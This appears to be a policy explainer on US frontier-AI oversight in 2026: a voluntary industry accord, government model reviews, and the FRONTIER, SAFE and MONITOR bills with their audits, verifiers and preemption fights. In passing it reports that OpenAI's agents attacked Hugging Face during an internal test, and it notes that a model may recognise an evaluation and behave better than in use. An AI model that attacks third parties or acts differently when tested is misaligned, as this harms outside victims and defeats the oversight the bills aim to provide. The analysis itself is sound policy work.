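1. controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

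The signatories added that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but for now it carries no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. None of the four promises gives the auditor power to stop a release.

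A company that broke its word might still be liable under older law. If it told customers that an auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could call that deception. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks within 120 days (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). He would have to decide whether to sue companies over an arrangement he helps run.

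The SI Force and the signatories met on 3 December and agreed on dates. The signatories are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders will at least be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but they won't learn from this what the auditor may see. Anthropic could presumably name METR, which already works in its offices, as its auditor. Meta's committee would consist of directors whom Zuckerberg can replace.

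President Biden obtained similar promises in 2023. Companies made some progress on testing and security but less on public reporting, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep their promises, and only some said they would.

### How the government reviews models now

The Commerce Department's small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had carried out about 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to a Romanian report in Jurnalul, *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed (Fortune (2026)). According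 to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, by the consultant Goryachev (2026), the resulting framework lets developers submit a model up to 30 days before its release, and officials keep the qualifying threshold secret.

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but needs statutory authority to impose a duty on a private company. The review therefore depends on the developers' consent. But the administration has shown that it can put pressure on developers who refuse. In June it used export controls to hold up Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration lifted the controls around the end of the month.

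Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or gives it to foreign nationals in the United States. A model sold online reaches foreigners at once, so an export restriction can delay the whole launch. But Congress wrote the law to control who obtains a technology, and it contains no alignment test that a developer could prepare for and pass. In July, according to Lau and colleagues, the administration was considering an industry-supported regulator for AI models, like the body that supervises American stockbrokers.

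### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would administer it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each with its own duties and those of any tier below it.

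| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, measured over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
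| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, measured the same way | Let a licensed private verifier assess its risks continuously, with access to unredacted records |

The bill would improve on California's SB 53 in three ways. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company couldn't comply by promising almost nothing. The bill would require the outside audits that California's legislators removed. Its definition of a reportable incident includes loss of control even if no one is injured or killed, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

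The verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier decided that a model posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary could renew it only after finding that the danger still existed. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court.

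This power is narrow. If a verifier concluded that a company's precautions were poor but didn't think disaster was imminent, the secretary couldn't use an emergency order to stop the release. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that remembers June might value that limit on the government more than it dislikes the audits.

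Companies that broke the ordinary rules would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The maximum for defying an emergency order would be $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost a company with a run rate of $65 billion about $125 million, or $9 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day for one violation wouldn't make that company keep a promise to wait, but at the maximum fine it would lose money by ignoring an emergency order.

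Trahan revised the bill in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

### Government testers or a licence

Two stronger proposals appeared at the start of December. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.) Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the two with the revised FRONTIER Act and judge SAFE the strongest of the three.

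| | FRONTIER | SAFE draft | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Commerce Department |
| Who evaluates models | Licensed private verifiers | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What a developer must satisfy | Its own framework; no binding federal safety standard | Safety standards set by the government | A regulator that must approve each advanced model |
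| Power to stop a model | Emergency suspension (July version) | Block a release; emergency halt | Refuse approval for release |
| Automated AI research | Disclosure and audits | Limits on speed and inputs; required human oversight | No licence until release |
| Cost of a breach or failure | Daily fines (July version) | Lost release; liability to third parties | Lost release |
| Stricter state laws | Survive (November version) | Survive | Survive |

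SAFE's evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a licence that applied only at release would have come too late. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would help victims such as Hugging Face that have no contract to rely on.

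SAFE is also the only one of the three that would let a regulator control the pace of development. CAISI could require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the inputs it uses to develop frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. As with Khanna's proposed ban, the effect on existing research would depend on how much a person must do, so CAISI would have to define "meaningful".

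Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, those provisions would start around the end of 2028. Amodei has warned that more capable agents could do enormous damage well before then.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a weaker alternative. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, who supports the bill. This would give the government better information about automated research without limiting that research.

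### Whether a federal law should override the states

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, has blocked agreement since 2025. Republicans first proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote it so that states had to comply to get certain federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. It did this partly because Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

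Supporters of preemption then failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that have them. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed the Great American AI Act, the draft from which FRONTIER came. It offered a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build models in return for audits of the largest developers. States could still regulate how people use AI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for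 frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the ban on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

FRONTIER's July version covered less. It would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois safety laws in mind. States would have kept their general laws, so California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, could probably have continued. State attorneys general could also have helped enforce the federal rules. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stricter state laws. Trahan's revision would override only weaker ones, which is called floor preemption.

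Suppose Congress requires audits and California later requires official approval for every frontier model. If federal law overrides all state safety rules, the developer needs only the audit. Under floor preemption, where federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed, it also needs California's approval. Because it sells the same model everywhere, a refusal in California could delay the national launch. A developer might accept a fairly strict federal law to avoid that risk. It has much less reason to accept one with floor preemption, which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one.

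Supporters of state laws have another reason to prefer a floor. If Congress overrode the states and a later administration stopped enforcing the federal law, states could not fill the gap with stricter rules. ArcaMax quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Senators discussed a bargain of this kind in the autumn. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar considered a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The law would let the government block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In return, the law would override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill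 would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a deal still looked distant in October.

### Which parts the companies support

Trump dismissed the calls for regulation in September by asking when an industry's leaders had ever wanted rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". DuPont's leaders asked for a limit on CFCs in 1986, but they expected to make more money from the substitutes. Like DuPont, AI companies may want some rules and not others.

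Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Those are the parts of FRONTIER closest to what the companies promised in the accord. A company commits to much less by agreeing to an audit than by agreeing that a bad audit can stop a release.

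Anthropic has gone furthest in supporting the second. Amodei has asked for an agency that could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use. These powers are closer to SAFE than to FRONTIER. His proposed delay of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor would also need something like SAFE's power over the pace of research. Amodei's support for these powers doesn't commit Anthropic to every part of the SAFE draft, such as its liability rules.

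OpenAI called in September for a duty to publish progress towards recursive self-improvement, and Trahan's revision contains a version of that duty. OpenAI also strongly supported the Senate Commerce Committee talks. It has been less consistent about licences like MONITOR's, which Altman proposed in 2023 and opposed two years later.

Meta's position fits parts of SAFE better than it fits MONITOR. Zuckerberg objects to a fixed waiting period but has suggested that officials test partly trained models, which evaluators inside the company could do. But Meta has not offered to let those officials refuse a release, and it has spent money to oppose state regulation. Google welcomed the June order and signed the accord, but both are voluntary, so we can't infer from them whether it would accept a binding veto.

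NetChoice, a trade group whose members have long included Google and Meta, objected to enforceable audits in the June draft. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, warned that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A trade group doesn't necessarily speak for every member on every clause, but members can benefit from its opposition while praising audits themselves. A company's position on the draft's text is therefore better evidence than its general support for oversight.

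### Practical objections

**Nobody has agreed on the tests.** A frontier model may recognise an evaluation and behave better than it would in use. FRONTIER's verifiers would also have to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, accepts that the technology is hard to measure. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that competing verifiers would adapt faster than detailed rules written into law. Competition could produce better tests, or it could lead companies to look for the most lenient verifier. Auditors can already check simpler things, such as whether a monitor was switched on and whether the company followed its own framework. FRONTIER's yearly compliance audit would cover the second.

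Under FRONTIER, each very large developer would hire its own verifier, which might go easy on a valuable client. To guard against this, the bill would license verifiers, punish serious misstatements and have Congress's Government Accountability Office report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. SAFE would avoid the problem by using government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing an earlier blueprint, suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private market. Government testers can also face pressure, in this case from a president who wants American companies to go faster.

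**The government may lack the expertise.** The Institute for Security and Technology also points out that required pre-release testing works only as well as CAISI's staff and equipment allow. If CAISI is too small, it must either delay safe models or approve models without testing them properly. Private verifiers could add people, and FRONTIER would let them subcontract specialised work. But they would compete with CAISI and the developers for the same few researchers, so using private verifiers doesn't by itself create more expertise.

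**Small developers may not be able to afford it.** This objection largely doesn't apply to FRONTIER, because a start-up with $20 million in revenue would face neither the audit nor the continuous assessment. But according to the July summary, the under secretary could raise the thresholds, and the summary mentions no power to lower them. If training becomes much cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model and only have to publish a report on it, unless the secretary of commerce issued an emergency order. Requiring a licence for every sufficiently capable model would cover that company too, but would cost small companies more.

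FRONTIER would also partly address the trade-secrets objection by letting a company redact its published audit while the verifier saw everything. The public would depend on the verifier's judgement, as it depends on METR's in Anthropic's case.

### Prospects under a divided government

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a full House vote in December. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills quickly, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

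Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass. With 56 Senate seats, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to override a veto. In the House they hold at least 259 seats, and an override would also need up to 31 Republicans there.

Some Republicans might support these proposals. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch, and Maloy has put her name to SAFE. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants audits before release and continuous testing by government and independent experts (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking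 potential", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But AP found no consensus on preemption or on which ideas should go into a final bill.

Trump has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and still favours self-policing. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 also ruled out a new AI agency, though a regulator inside the Commerce Department might be acceptable. Disclosure and audits have the best chance, because the signatories have already accepted the idea and Trump signed the same page. He is less likely to accept a law that requires officials to block unsafe models, even though his administration delayed Anthropic's model in June. If he demanded full preemption as a condition of signing, he could lose the support of Democrats who now want stricter state laws to survive.
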